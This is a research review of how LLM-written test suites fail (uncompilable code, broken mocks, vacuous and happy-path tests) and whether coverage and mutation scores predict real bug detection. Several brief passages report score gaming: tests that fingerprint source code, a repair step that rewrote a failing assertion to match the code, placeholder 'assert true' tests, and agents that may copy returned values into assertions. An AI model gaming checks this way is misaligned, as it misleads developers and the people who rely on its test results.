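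A score of 98.6% also leaves little room for equivalent mutants, which no test of behaviour can catch. Either Cosmic Ray creates very few of them on these files, or some tests detect changes that don't affect what the program does. Kammler and Sobania found such tests during development. As described in the section on scoring, these tests compare the source code, or a short fingerprint calculated from it, with a stored value. Testuary now removes them from the first drafts and blocks the agents from adding them. Kammler and Sobania describe them as occasional but don't give a count or say whether they came from the first drafts or from the agent meant to raise the score.

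## How generated suites fail

A generated test can go wrong in five ways. It may fail to compile or to import the code it should test. Its setup may fail before it checks anything. It may expect the wrong value, check nothing, or check only ordinary cases. The first three problems usually make the test fail, so anyone who runs it will notice. The last two are harder to spot because the test passes.

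### Two counts of the failures

Jain and colleagues sorted failures by the type of error in the test logs. Across the ten models, the most common problem was a test with no assertion. Wrong assertions and timeouts came next, followed by undefined names and faulty indentation.

These results are for test completion, and full suites may fail in different proportions. Indentation errors, for instance, are probably more common in test completion, because a new Python test has to match the indentation of the file around it. Import errors are probably rarer there, since the existing file already contains working imports.

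A test without assertions runs without error. Jain and colleagues filtered these tests out and counted them as failures. The full-suite task seems to have no such filter, since they warn that suites without assertions could be used to game its scores.

The type of error doesn't always show the cause. In one task, Codestral wrote a test for a function that works out a Python import path from a file name. The test called the function with the path of `simple_app.py` and expected "simple_app". The log records a wrong assertion, but the test failed because it neither created the file nor mocked the functions that look for it.

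Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) give counts for newer models in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*. Their benchmark, ObligBench, contains 895 complex Java functions, each in the top 5% of their sample on at least one of two complexity measures. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B.

Each model wrote tests in four ways: directly, after planning, after planning and with one revision based on a list of uncaught mutants, and through Panta, a tool that generates and repairs tests. This produced 14,320 tests, each a complete test file for one function.

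| Outcome | Test files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran successfully | 10,329 | 72.1% |
| Did not compile | 1,437 | 10.0% |
| Stopped with an unexpected error | 707 | 4.9% |
| Wrong assertion | 623 | 4.4% |
| Timeout or other failure while running | 54 | 0.4% |
| Placeholder from Panta | 1,073 | 7.5% |
| Unclassified | 97 | 0.7% |

Compilation and execution failures add up to 19.7% of all tests. Shi and colleagues also report that wrong assertions make up 15.6% of failures when Panta's placeholders are counted as failures, and 22% of the tests that failed to compile or run.

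Qwen3-Coder accounts for most of the failures. It failed on 65.3% of its tests, compared with 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Gemini and 17.5% for Gemma. Excluding Qwen3-Coder lowers the overall failure rate, including placeholders, from 28% to about 15%.

These are single functions rather than whole files. Shi and colleagues also packaged each one as a small project that compiles on its own, so the models had to handle few of the dependencies that cause problems in TestGenEval.

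### The test does not compile or import

A model that sees only part of a project has to guess what the rest contains. If it gets a class or library name wrong in a compiled language such as Java, the compiler rejects the whole test file. Python raises an error when it reaches the faulty import or name.

*BreakGuard* (2026) measured this problem on tests meant to detect when updating a library breaks the software that depends on it. With one attempt per test, only 33.5% of the tests from the best configuration compiled. In the logs of 3,851 failed files, 62% of the errors came from names the compiler could not find, and another 22% came from packages that did not exist.

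This failure rate is far above the 10% on ObligBench, probably because tests that involve outside libraries give the model more names to get wrong. The model may also have contributed, since *BreakGuard*'s best configuration used a Qwen3-Coder model, and the weakest model on ObligBench is from the same family.

ObligBench's tests failed to compile for more varied reasons. The most common, with 446 cases, was trying to use a private function or field, which code outside the class can't access in Java. Undefined names accounted for 432.

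Models sometimes invent a class when one is missing. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* reports that these extra classes were a common cause of tests that didn't compile or pass. Some were empty placeholders, and some replaced classes that the project already had. If a test with an invented class passes, it may be testing that class instead of the real one. In that study, only about half of the tests that models wrote from a plain prompt passed.

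### The set-up breaks

A test that compiles must still build the objects that the code needs. *TAM-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for maintaining existing tests, found that errors during execution made up over 60% of invalid outputs for most models. In Java, the most frequent errors came from trying to use a missing object or read past the end of a list. The models also tended to fail on the same files.

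One TestGenEval example is `MigrationAutodetector`, the Django class from the first section that compares two states of a project. Its constructor, the code that runs when a program creates an object, takes both states as inputs. In simplified form, GPT-4o's test began like this:

```python
from_state = MagicMock(spec=ProjectState)
to_state = MagicMock(spec=ProjectState)
detector = MigrationAutodetector(from_state, to_state, questioner)
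```

The setting `spec=ProjectState` makes each mock pass as a `ProjectState` but limits it to attributes found on the class itself. The `models` attribute, which holds the project's database models, is missing from the mock because a real `ProjectState` gets it only when the instance is created. The constructor of `MigrationAutodetector` reads `from_state.models`, which raises an error, so the test fails before it reaches an assertion.

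Adding the line `from_state.models = {}` would have got the test past this point. One line in the constructor, which was in the file GPT-4o had been given, shows that this is needed. Llama 3.1 405B, which succeeded on this file, defined a small database model and checked that the class reported one change.

The endless loop mentioned in the first section arose in Django's `ExceptionReporter`, which collects the details of an error to show to developers. It needs a traceback, Python's record of the function calls that led to the error. A traceback is a chain in which each record has an attribute `tb_next` that holds the next record. In the last one, `tb_next` is `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The code follows the chain with a loop of roughly this form:

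```python
while tb is not None:
    ...              # save the details of this record
    tb = tb.tb_next
```

Codestral supplied `mock.Mock()` as the traceback. A basic mock creates attributes on demand, so each `tb_next` was another mock. The loop ends only when it reaches `None`, so it ran until the time limit. Jain and colleagues write that the mock must return a non-null value, which is presumably a slip. Setting `tb.tb_next = None` would have stopped the loop after one record. A simpler solution is to raise a real error in the test, catch it and use its traceback.

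GPT-4o's mock had too few attributes and Codestral's had too many. GPT-4o's mistake is much easier to fix because the error message includes the name of the missing attribute, while a timeout shows only that the test did not finish.

Tests can also fail when they use real objects. Another Django file contains classes for searching a database, including one for exact matches. GPT-4o and Llama gave that class an object that names a field but lacks the type information the class needs. Codestral used a real field, which worked.

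Tests in C also have to track memory. *SPARC* (2026), which presents a C test generator, examined 304 tests that still failed after three rounds of repair. The most common cause was calling helper functions that didn't exist. In 15.8% of cases, the model had miscounted memory allocations. These tests simulate a memory shortage by making, say, the third allocation fail. The model counted from the start of the program instead of from the start of the simulation, so the wrong allocation failed.

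### The expected value is wrong

When the set-up works, the model still has to predict what the code will return. In one TestGenEval task, Codestral tested OPTICS, a scikit-learn method that sorts data points into groups. Its test ran OPTICS with `min_maxima_ratio` values of 0.001 and 0.01 and asserted that the groups would differ, but they were identical. The setting's name suggests that it affects the grouping, but a model would have to work through the calculation to find out whether this difference in values changes the groups for a particular dataset.

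Wrong assertions affected only 4.4% of the test files on ObligBench, but many of the other files failed before the models' predictions could be checked. The most common failure was an unexpected runtime error when the models wrote tests directly, and a wrong assertion when they planned first, with or without the mutant list. Planning gave the lowest overall failure rate, 21.5% compared with 32.7% for writing directly. Perhaps a plan helps a model choose valid inputs and build the right objects, but helps less with calculating the result.

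Shi and colleagues point out that coverage tools may still count the lines that ran before an assertion failed, which can make a broken test look useful. TestGenEval avoids this by counting only passing tests, but neither benchmark can detect a wrong value that the model copied from faulty code.

### The test checks nothing

One of the assertion-free tests that Codestral generated in TestGenEval creates a Matplotlib figure with four panels, calls the function that adjusts the spacing between them, and closes the figure. The test would fail if the function crashed, but not if it set the spacing wrongly or did nothing.

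A vacuous test is one that would pass even if the code did nothing useful. Some vacuous tests have assertions. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task on paperless-ngx, a program that organises documents. The benchmark replaces the body of a function that processes email with a single line that returns 0, to check whether the tests fail.

GPT-5.4 tested the function on a mailbox whose two messages the program had already seen. It asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left both messages in place. The working function passes these assertions, but so would a function that does nothing. The reference solution used unread messages, which the function should mark as read, and unwanted ones, which it should delete, so its tests fail on the do-nothing replacement. GPT-5.4's assertions were correct and fairly specific, so the problem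 was the scenario it chose.

Pasternak and colleagues measured how common vacuous tests are in the suites that coding agents wrote for 240 projects. They replaced the body of every function with a stub, a minimal stand-in that does no work. In Python the stub returns `None`. In C++ and Rust it is empty, returns a default value or raises an error. They then ran all the tests that had passed on the real code:

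```
vacuous-test rate = tests that still pass on the stubs / tests that pass on the real code
```

In the shipping example, the test that ignores the price would still pass, while the one that expects 11 would fail.

| Author of the suite | All projects | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Cursor | 12.3% | 7.4% | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Codex | 8.1% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
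| Human developers | 10.7% | 7.9% | 10.1% | 13.2% |

On this measure the agents did about as well as the developers. When Pasternak and colleagues compared them project by project, the agents' average rate was 0.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from 3.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher. The prompt told the agents not to write tests that assert nothing or that only check that a call doesn't raise an error, and their rates might be higher without that instruction.

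The measure can misclassify tests in both directions. A useful test that correctly expects a function to return nothing for a certain input will pass on the stub. A test that expects an error may also pass because the stub raises one. But a test that checks only that the result isn't `None` will fail on a Python stub, so the measure doesn't count it as vacuous, even though the test would miss almost any realistic bug.

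Counting assertions would not reliably identify vacuous tests. All three agents wrote more assertions per line of test code than the developers did, yet two of them had higher vacuous-test rates. In a comparison of tests from open-source projects, *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classified 14.63% of agents' assertions as weak, which was not much higher than the share in human-written tests. The difference was larger for assertions of an unrecognised form, which made up 11.58% of agents' assertions and 1.46% of people's. Some of these may call a project's own helper functions, but others use methods that don't exist.

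Tools can also produce vacuous tests when they try to recover from a failed attempt. When Panta cannot produce a working test, it outputs a placeholder that asserts true is true. It did this for 30% of its tasks on ObligBench, and Shi and colleagues had to exclude these files so that they didn't count as successes. The tool in *Context Matters* (2026) inserts a default assertion so that each test keeps at least a minimal check. In one C library, *SPARC*'s model tested a calculation with an empty list, which makes the function return at once. When the assertion failed, the repair step changed it to match that early return, so the test passed without running the calculation.

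Agents sometimes write tests only for temporary use. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the test files agents write contain more print statements than assertions. An agent can read the printed values and judge whether they look right, but if someone later reruns the file as a regression test, it will pass whatever it prints.

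### The test checks only ordinary cases

A suite can have good assertions and still miss bugs because it uses only ordinary inputs, which programmers call testing the happy path. Shi and colleagues designed an evaluation method, BlindSpotEval, to find what generated tests leave out. It has three measures, one for each stage of a test: preparing the inputs, running the code and checking the result.

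**Boundary-value adequacy** is the share of an input's special values that the test uses, averaged over all inputs. The special values depend on the input's type and the code. They include zero and a negative value for a number, an empty value for a string or list, and null (Java's equivalent of `None`) for an object reference. If the code compares a number with 20, they also include values below, at and above 20.

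**Control-flow adequacy** measures how well a test checks the paths through the code. The method forces each condition to be always true and then always false, and gives half a point for each change the test detects. It also removes error-handling code in catch blocks, code in default branches (which handle any value not listed separately), and instructions that raise errors. A path the test never reaches scores zero.

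**Oracle strength** measures how well a test's assertions detect wrong behavior. The method changes a function's return value, for example by adding one to a number, or the type of error it raises. The score is the share of these changes that the test detects, counting only changes in code the test runs.

For the last two measures, a crash doesn't normally count as detection, because the test may have noticed the change only by accident.

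Under the same rules, a single test of the `shipping` function, checking that a 3-kilogram standard parcel costs 11, would get a boundary score of 35%. The test uses one of the five special values for weight (negative, zero, and below, at and above 20) and one of the two for express delivery (true and false), and the score is the average of 20% and 50%.

The test checks its one case well but leaves out most of the others. It detects one of the four forced conditions, since making every parcel express changes the price to 22. Making every parcel too heavy only causes a crash. The test never triggers the error, so it gets no credit for that, and its control-flow score is 0.5 out of 3, or 17%. But the assertion would fail if the function returned 12 instead of 11, so the test's oracle strength is 100%.

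The models' tests showed a similar pattern. They used true and false for over 93% of the inputs that called for them, but null for only 34.8%, an empty text or list for 38.8% and a negative number for 23.8%. The last three make up about three quarters of all the special values on the list. Shi and colleagues suggest that models do better when the code shows what to try. For example, when the code compared an input with a particular text, the tests always tried a different text.

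Catch blocks had the lowest control-flow score, 0.100 out of 1, and default branches scored 0.312. A test usually has to trigger an error to reach a catch block, such as a failure in another part of the program. Even a test that reaches one could fail to detect its removal, because some catch blocks do little more than log the error.

The assertions were much better, with an oracle strength of 0.842 for returned values. Their main weakness was in checking objects with several parts. When the method substituted default values for the data used to build an object, the tests detected the change in 53 of 163 cases. The tests also checked errors less precisely (0.625), often because an assertion accepted any type of error.

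A suite could have a high score on ordinary mutation testing while barely testing how the code handles errors. The Java tool PIT created mutants for only 1.4% of the instructions that raise errors and for 45% of the catch blocks.

The boundary scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The method could not determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs, so it may have missed some special values that the tests did use. It also requires a null test for every input that can be null, even if the developers never meant the function to accept null.

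Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 and Gemma on 700 simple functions, and negative and empty inputs were still among the least tested, so complexity is not the main cause. The prompt made a bigger difference. GPT-5.4 tried null in 33% of applicable cases when it wrote tests directly and in 66% when it planned them first. It seems able to identify null as an important input but often omits it unless prompted to plan.

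People's tests favour ordinary cases too. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research on this bias but did not measure it. Pasternak and colleagues provide some direct evidence, since the developers' suites missed more than half of the listed edge cases. The agents missed fewer, but their prompt asked for error paths and edge cases, which the developers may not have tried to cover fully.

### Which failures remain

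When agents can run their tests, their finished suites now have almost no compilation errors or broken set-up. In Pasternak and colleagues' experiment, at most 0.2% of any agent's tests failed on the original code. *SPARC* repaired 91% of compilation errors and 75% of crashes, but only 25% of memory errors, whose messages show a symptom but not its cause.

These failures are still common in single attempts. On ObligBench, 13.4% of GPT-5.4's tests failed even though each function came with everything it needed to compile. Many suites in the 100-class study by Al-Ahmad and colleagues did not run.

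Failed assertions have become rare in agents' suites for the same reason, but this is weaker evidence of progress because an agent may have copied the value that the code returned into the assertion.

Generated suites still contain vacuous tests, at a rate now close to that of human-written suites. Better instructions may not lower this rate much. On 41 projects, the longer prompt raised Codex's coverage and mutation score but lowered its vacuous-test rate only from 3.9% to 3.6%.

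When models write tests without specific instructions, their most persistent problem seems to be that they favor ordinary cases. *SWE Atlas* found the same problem in agents, which tested what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or what it should leave unchanged. Explicit requests for edge cases help, but less on large projects. Codex covered 86% of the listed edge cases on projects of up to 1,000 lines and 53% on those of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, where the developers covered 43%.

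## Whether the scores predict finding real bugs

A suite that skips unusual inputs can still cover most of a file and catch most of its mutants. Developers care more about real bugs, so they need to know whether suites with higher scores also find more of those. Checking this requires real bugs with known fixes, which most of the studies below take from Defects4J, a collection drawn from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the corrected code and at least one test that only the corrected code passes.

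### Do mutants behave like real bugs?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real bugs in five Java programs. They compared pairs of developers' test suites that differed only in one test, which exposed the bug. If mutants resemble real bugs, the suite with that test should also catch more mutants, and it did in 362 of 480 pairs (75%). Statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, rose in only 222 pairs (46%). In the other 258, the extra test exposed a real bug without executing any new statements. The mutation score still rose in 153 of those, though usually by only a few mutants.

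For 95 of the bugs (27%), the exposing test caught no additional mutants. Better mutation rules could imitate 32 of them, such as one where the code searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. The other 63 do not correspond to any small edit that a tool could plausibly make. Most of these came from a wrong algorithm, which the developers had to change or rewrite.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 suites with three older tools. For 194 bugs, some of these suites found the bug and others missed it. For 182 of those bugs, the suites that found the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites executed. Mutation score tracked bug detection better than statement coverage did in four of the five programs.

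When coverage stayed the same, the mutants most often linked to real bugs came from changing comparisons, changing logical conditions and deleting statements. But about two thirds of the mutants that Cosmic Ray's rules produce for the `shipping` function come from its arithmetic symbols, so TestGenEval's mutation score may give a lot of weight to changes that are less like real bugs.

### The dispute over suite size

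A large test suite will usually cover more code, catch more mutants and find more bugs than a small one, even if its tests are chosen at random. Coverage could therefore appear to predict bug detection only because both increase with the number of tests.

To separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites of fixed sizes from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They used mutants to measure effectiveness, so their results don't directly concern real bugs. Coverage and mutation score were closely related when size was ignored, but the relationship always weakened among suites of the same size, by an amount that depended on the program. For the date library Joda Time, the correlation fell from between 0.80 and 0.85 to about zero. For Apache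 POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. They conclude that developers can use low coverage to find where tests are missing, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar analysis using real bugs in C and Java programs. With suite size held constant, mutation score correlated weakly with bug detection, but the suites with the highest scores found significantly more bugs than random suites of the same size.

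These two findings are compatible because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs. So most differences in mutation score come from mutants unrelated to the bug in question, but a suite that catches nearly all the mutants will probably also catch the few that behave like the bug.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, argue against holding suite size fixed because they don't consider it a confounding variable. Developers often write one test for each function or use case, so a suite grows as it becomes more thorough, and small suites with high coverage hardly exist in practice. Random suites of a fixed size are therefore unlike anything a developer would write. The objection seems especially strong for TestGenEval, where the model determines how many tests each file gets.

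### The same question for language models

These results all concern tests written by people or older tools. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analysis with tests written by language models. They selected 318 buggy methods from 17 Defects4J projects and asked 11 models from six developers to test them. Two models ran both with and without reasoning, making 13 settings. Each prompt contained the method and some surrounding code, such as the fields and other methods of its class.

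For every method, each setting produced one suite from the fixed version and another from the buggy version, totaling 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite detects a bug if at least one of its tests passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one.

For this table, the models wrote their test suites from the fixed code, which imitates regression testing. Zhao and colleagues averaged each score over methods to get one data point per setting, then calculated how closely the averages tracked the share of bugs detected. The last column repeats the calculation with exactly ten tests per suite.

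| Score | Correlation with bugs detected | With ten tests per suite |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.589 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.493 | 0.532 |

Branch coverage and mutation score each account for about 74% of the variation in bug detection among the settings, while statement coverage accounts for about 38%. Modified condition coverage, a stricter measure that requires every combination of the parts of a condition, predicted bug detection no better than statement coverage. The normalised mutation score did worst, and its correlation was not statistically significant. It leaves out code that the suite never reaches, where any bug will certainly go undetected.

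Suite size mattered much less than in the older studies. The number of tests correlated with bug detection at only about 0.4, which was also not significant, and fixing the number at ten changed little. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the suites were built. The earlier researchers drew a set number of tests from a pool for the whole project, so larger suites automatically exercised more of the program. A model writing tests for one method, by contrast, writes more when the method has more behaviour to check.

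Branch coverage may have done better than statement coverage because a bug often affects a case that has no line of its own. For example, the two tests in the section on scoring executed every line of `shipping` without trying standard delivery. The study's design may also have helped. If a developer fixed a bug by adding a condition, the fixed code given to the model included that condition, and a test that exercised it would probably hit the case that the buggy version got wrong. Code that has never had the bug might not contain such a hint.

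The advantage also depends on how coverage is averaged. When Zhao and colleagues pooled all the statements and branches instead of averaging over methods, so that long methods counted for more, statement coverage had a higher correlation than branch coverage (0.619 against 0.542). TestGenEval averages over files, which is closer to the calculation in the table.

### Why the pattern disappears within one model

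Within a single model, every score correlated only weakly with bug detection, and the correlations for coverage were typically below 0.2. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues drew 100 methods at random, 1,000 times. For each draw, they calculated the average coverage of the model's test suites and the share of bugs those suites detected. They then checked whether draws with higher coverage also had more bugs detected.

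A model has only one suite per method from the fixed code. If the researchers keep all its tests, two draws can differ only in which methods they contain. The calculation therefore roughly measures whether a model is more likely to catch the bug in a method it covers well than in one it covers badly.

Higher coverage often doesn't mean a test suite is better at finding bugs, because how hard a method is to cover has little to do with how hard its bug is to find. Suppose a model tests `shipping` with parcels of 3 and 25 kilograms, trying both standard and express delivery. The suite covers every branch but misses a bug that affects only parcels of exactly 20 kilograms. The same model then covers only half the branches of a long, complicated method, but that method's bug makes nearly every result wrong, so the first exact assertion catches it.

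When Zhao and colleagues compare models, each one faces roughly the same methods and bugs, so differences in the results mostly reflect how good the models are. A model that understands code well will notice more cases to test and write better assertions, so it scores higher on coverage and finds more bugs.

The correlation across models doesn't show that raising coverage makes a suite find more bugs, because more capable models may do better at both. An agent that gets a list of uncovered lines can raise its coverage without getting better at judging what the code should do. Zhao and colleagues say it's unclear when such gains lead to finding more bugs.

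The weak correlations within a model don't contradict the 2014 results on mutants. Just and colleagues took one bug at a time and compared many suites for the same code, whereas the within-model analysis compares suites for different code. A developer choosing between two suites for one file is also comparing suites for the same code, so the mutation score may still be a useful guide.

### When the code already contains the bug

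The strong correlations disappeared when the models wrote their tests from the buggy code. Coverage was then only weakly related to bug detection in every comparison, including the one across models.

Mutation testing doesn't work when the code already contains the bug, because a test that exposes the bug fails on the original code. Removing failing tests first, as TestGenEval appears to do, would discard the tests that found the bug and score only those that missed it.

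Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with `StringUtils.equals`, a method from the Apache Commons Lang library that checks whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several types of object, including `String`, which cannot change after its creation, and `StringBuilder`, which can. The method accepts any mixture of them. These are the parts that differ between the two versions, slightly shortened:

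```java
// Fixed version
if (cs1 instanceof String && cs2 instanceof String)
    return cs1.equals(cs2);
return CharSequenceUtils.regionMatches(...);  // compares the characters

// Buggy version
return cs1.equals(cs2);
```

The buggy version relies on the first object's `equals` method. For a `String`, that method returns true only if the other object is also a `String` with the same contents. Given the `String` "abc" and a `StringBuilder` containing "abc", the buggy version returns false and the fixed version returns true.

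The same model, with the same prompt template, wrote these assertions:

```java
// After reading the fixed version
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// After reading the buggy version
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

In both tests, the model chose an input that exposes the bug. The second test runs the faulty line and asserts the wrong value that the method returns, so it passes and gets full credit for coverage. It will fail once someone fixes the method.

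The model had some evidence of what the developers intended, because a method that accepts several types of text and belongs to a text utility library presumably compares the text and ignores the type. In this case, the model followed the code instead.

The example also helps explain why coverage stops being useful when the code already has a bug. A test written for correct code only has to run a line and record its result to catch a later bug that changes that result. If the code is already buggy, the test also has to check for the correct result rather than the one the code produces, and coverage measures only whether the test ran the line.

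Zhao and colleagues cite work by Dong Huang and colleagues, who found that models shown buggy code can write tests that expose the bugs, but do so much less often than models shown correct code. They also cite Hossain and colleagues, who found that documentation helps models infer the intended behaviour. To measure how well models find bugs in the code they are shown, a benchmark would have to plant or collect such bugs and count the tests that expose them.

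### What this means for TestGenEval

TestGenEval treats its files as correct, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a model would notice a bug already in the file.

Even for finding regressions, line coverage, which the benchmark uses to rank models, is a weaker signal than branch coverage or mutation score. The rank correlations in the replication imply that, for two settings picked at random, statement coverage would rank the one that finds more bugs first about 74% of the time, compared with about 88% for branch coverage or mutation score. TestGenEval reports mutation score but not branch coverage.

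The choice between line coverage and mutation score hardly mattered for the ten models of 2024, because both ranked them almost identically. But the correlation between the two scores was just 0.676 in the replication, which counted only tests that compile, so the choice will probably matter more for newer models.

The scores are better suited to comparing models than to judging a single test suite. If a model's tests cover 90% of one file and 60% of another, the replication gives little reason to expect them to be more likely to catch a bug in the first. Low coverage is still informative about a single suite, because tests cannot catch a bug in code they never run.

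It is uncertain how far these results apply to whole Python files, because the replication used single Java methods, one prompt and models from 2025. It included only bugs that a developer's test can expose, which leaves out bugs that are hard to test for. Defects4J is also public, so the models may have seen the developers' tests in training. Zhao and colleagues point out that the models wrote quite different tests for the buggy and fixed versions, which suggests that they responded to the code they were given. They were therefore probably not just reciting memorized tests, but some knowledge of the projects could still have helped.

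The comparison across models rests on 13 data points, four of which come from two models with reasoning switched on and off. The 95% interval for the correlation with bug detection is roughly 0.59 to 0.96 for branch coverage and 0.10 to 0.87 for statement coverage. Branch coverage also correlated more strongly when suites had three, five or ten tests, but those comparisons reuse the same models and bugs. It's fairly safe to say that branch coverage carries some information about bug detection, but how much more it carries than line coverage is less certain.

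Researchers could settle much of the question of whether the scores predict finding real bugs by using TestGenEval's own files. Each file comes from a pull request that fixed a reported bug, so the project's history contains versions from before and after the fix. Researchers could show a model the fixed file, run the tests it writes on both versions and count how many of the real bugs those tests catch. Showing the model the earlier file instead would test whether it can find a bug that is already there.

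## How this differs from writing graders for unseen solutions

A grader is a program that accepts or rejects solutions written by others, and its author usually has to finish it before those solutions exist. Coding benchmarks use graders to score models. In SWE-bench, for example, a model's bug fix counts only if it passes tests that the model never sees.

Developers also use graders in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earned a high reward. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave a program a reward of +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise.

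Graders for code consist largely of tests, so a model that scores well on TestGenEval might seem well suited to writing them. But the two jobs differ in several ways:

| | Whole-file test generation | Writing a grader |
|---|---|---|
| What the author sees | The finished source file | A description of the task, sometimes with a reference implementation |
| Where expected values come from | What the code does | What the description requires |
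| What the tests have to judge | One program and small edits of it | Any solution that someone might submit |
| Where the wrong versions come from | A mutation tool with fixed rules | People or models, possibly a model in training to pass the grader |

Zhao and colleagues point out that language models usually write tests from the code under test, while people often start from the requirements. A grader's author has to start from the requirements even with a reference implementation, because it is only one of many correct solutions.

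### Two kinds of error

A grader makes a false rejection when it fails a correct solution and a false acceptance when it passes a wrong one. Each error has its own rate:

```
false rejection rate  = correct solutions rejected / all correct solutions
false acceptance rate = wrong solutions accepted / all wrong solutions
```

Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are correct, and the grader rejects 8 of the correct ones and accepts 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 20% and its false acceptance rate is 25%. Of the 47 solutions it accepts, 32 (68%) are correct.

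That last figure depends on which model submits the solutions. If a weaker model gets only 10 of 100 solutions right and the error rates stay the same, the grader will accept 8 correct solutions and about 22 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the accepted solutions are correct. A grader that works tolerably for a strong model could therefore mostly reward wrong solutions when used to train a weak one.

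The errors also harm training in different ways. A false rejection withholds a reward the model has earned, and if a grader rejects every correct solution to a task, the model can learn nothing useful from that task. A false acceptance rewards the model for code that doesn't work.

### What the mutation score leaves out

The share of mutants that a suite misses is a kind of false acceptance rate, but it covers only small edits of one program. People and models also submit programs that are wrong in larger ways.

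Consider four tests for the `shipping` function from the section on scoring. They check that a 3-kilogram parcel costs 11 by standard delivery and 22 by express, that a 20-kilogram standard parcel costs 45, and that a 25-kilogram parcel raises an error. Together they catch all five mutants in that section's table. But they also accept this program:

```python
def shipping(weight, express):
    if weight > 20:
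        raise ValueError("too heavy")
    cost = 45 if weight == 20 else 11
    return cost * 2 if express else cost
```

One incorrect program charges every parcel under 20 kilograms as if it weighed 3 kilograms. No single small edit to the original would produce this program, so the mutation score doesn't show that the tests accept it. Adding a test with a 10-kilogram parcel would reject it.

TestGenEval doesn't measure false rejection at all. Jain and colleagues run each suite on only one program that they treat as correct, the file under test. Here is a test that passes on the original `shipping`:

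```python
def test_refuses_heavy_parcel():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="too heavy"):
        shipping(25, False)
```

Suppose the task description requires only that the function raise an error for parcels over 20 kilograms. Another programmer might write `ValueError("maximum weight is 20 kg")`, which is just as correct, but the test would reject it. The test is over-specified, meaning it requires more than the description does. It is still fine as a regression test, and even useful if other code reads the message.

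If the test were made less strict and accepted any error, it would pass a program that crashed on heavy parcels by accident. The author could instead add the required error type to the description, so that everyone who attempts the task knows about it. Writing a grader therefore involves deciding which details matter and making sure the description mentions them.

Over-specified tests can even raise a mutation score. While building TestSuiteBench, Egashira and colleagues found 20 applications whose specification required an error message to contain an exact position in the source code, such as line 24 of a certain file. The position was different in every mutant, so a single test for that message would have caught them all. The same test would also have rejected almost any correct program written by someone else. Egashira and colleagues removed these requirements and the tests that checked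 them.

### Writing tests from a specification

TestSuiteBench is closer to grader writing than TestGenEval is, because it gives agents a specification and no code. Its applications come from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. The median specification has about 5,600 words, and the median reference suite has 679 tests.

A vague specification would make any result hard to interpret, so Egashira and colleagues had agents write programs and tests from each draft of the specification, then corrected the draft where it had caused failures. They repeated this until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests.

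The validity rate is the share of a suite's tests that pass on the reference implementation. The mutation score counts only mutants that valid tests catch. In a separate task, the same models wrote a program from each specification, and Egashira and colleagues ran those programs against the reference tests.

| Model | Validity rate | Mutation score | Reference tests its own programs pass | Cost of a suite |
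|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The stronger models usually predicted the right behaviour but missed around half of the mutants or more. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The two scores aren't on the same scale, though, and building might be easier because a loop that reads every file on a list will handle two files as well as one, while a tester has to think of trying two.

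One mutant changes a command in the code-search program ast-grep that should accept several files, so that it ignores the second. Opus tested the command with two files and caught the mutant, while Sol used one file and missed it. Another mutant returns a script for the Zsh shell when the user asks for one for the Elvish shell. Opus requested the Elvish script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the program's commands, so the Zsh script passed.

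Sol's suites had about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites, while Opus's had about 9% fewer. Sol's mutation score rose with more reasoning, from 31.3% at the lowest effort tested to 46.5% at the highest. Sol's main difficulty was choosing what to test, because when Egashira and colleagues gave it the working reference program to run as well as the specification, its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4% but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

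#### Would these suites work as graders?

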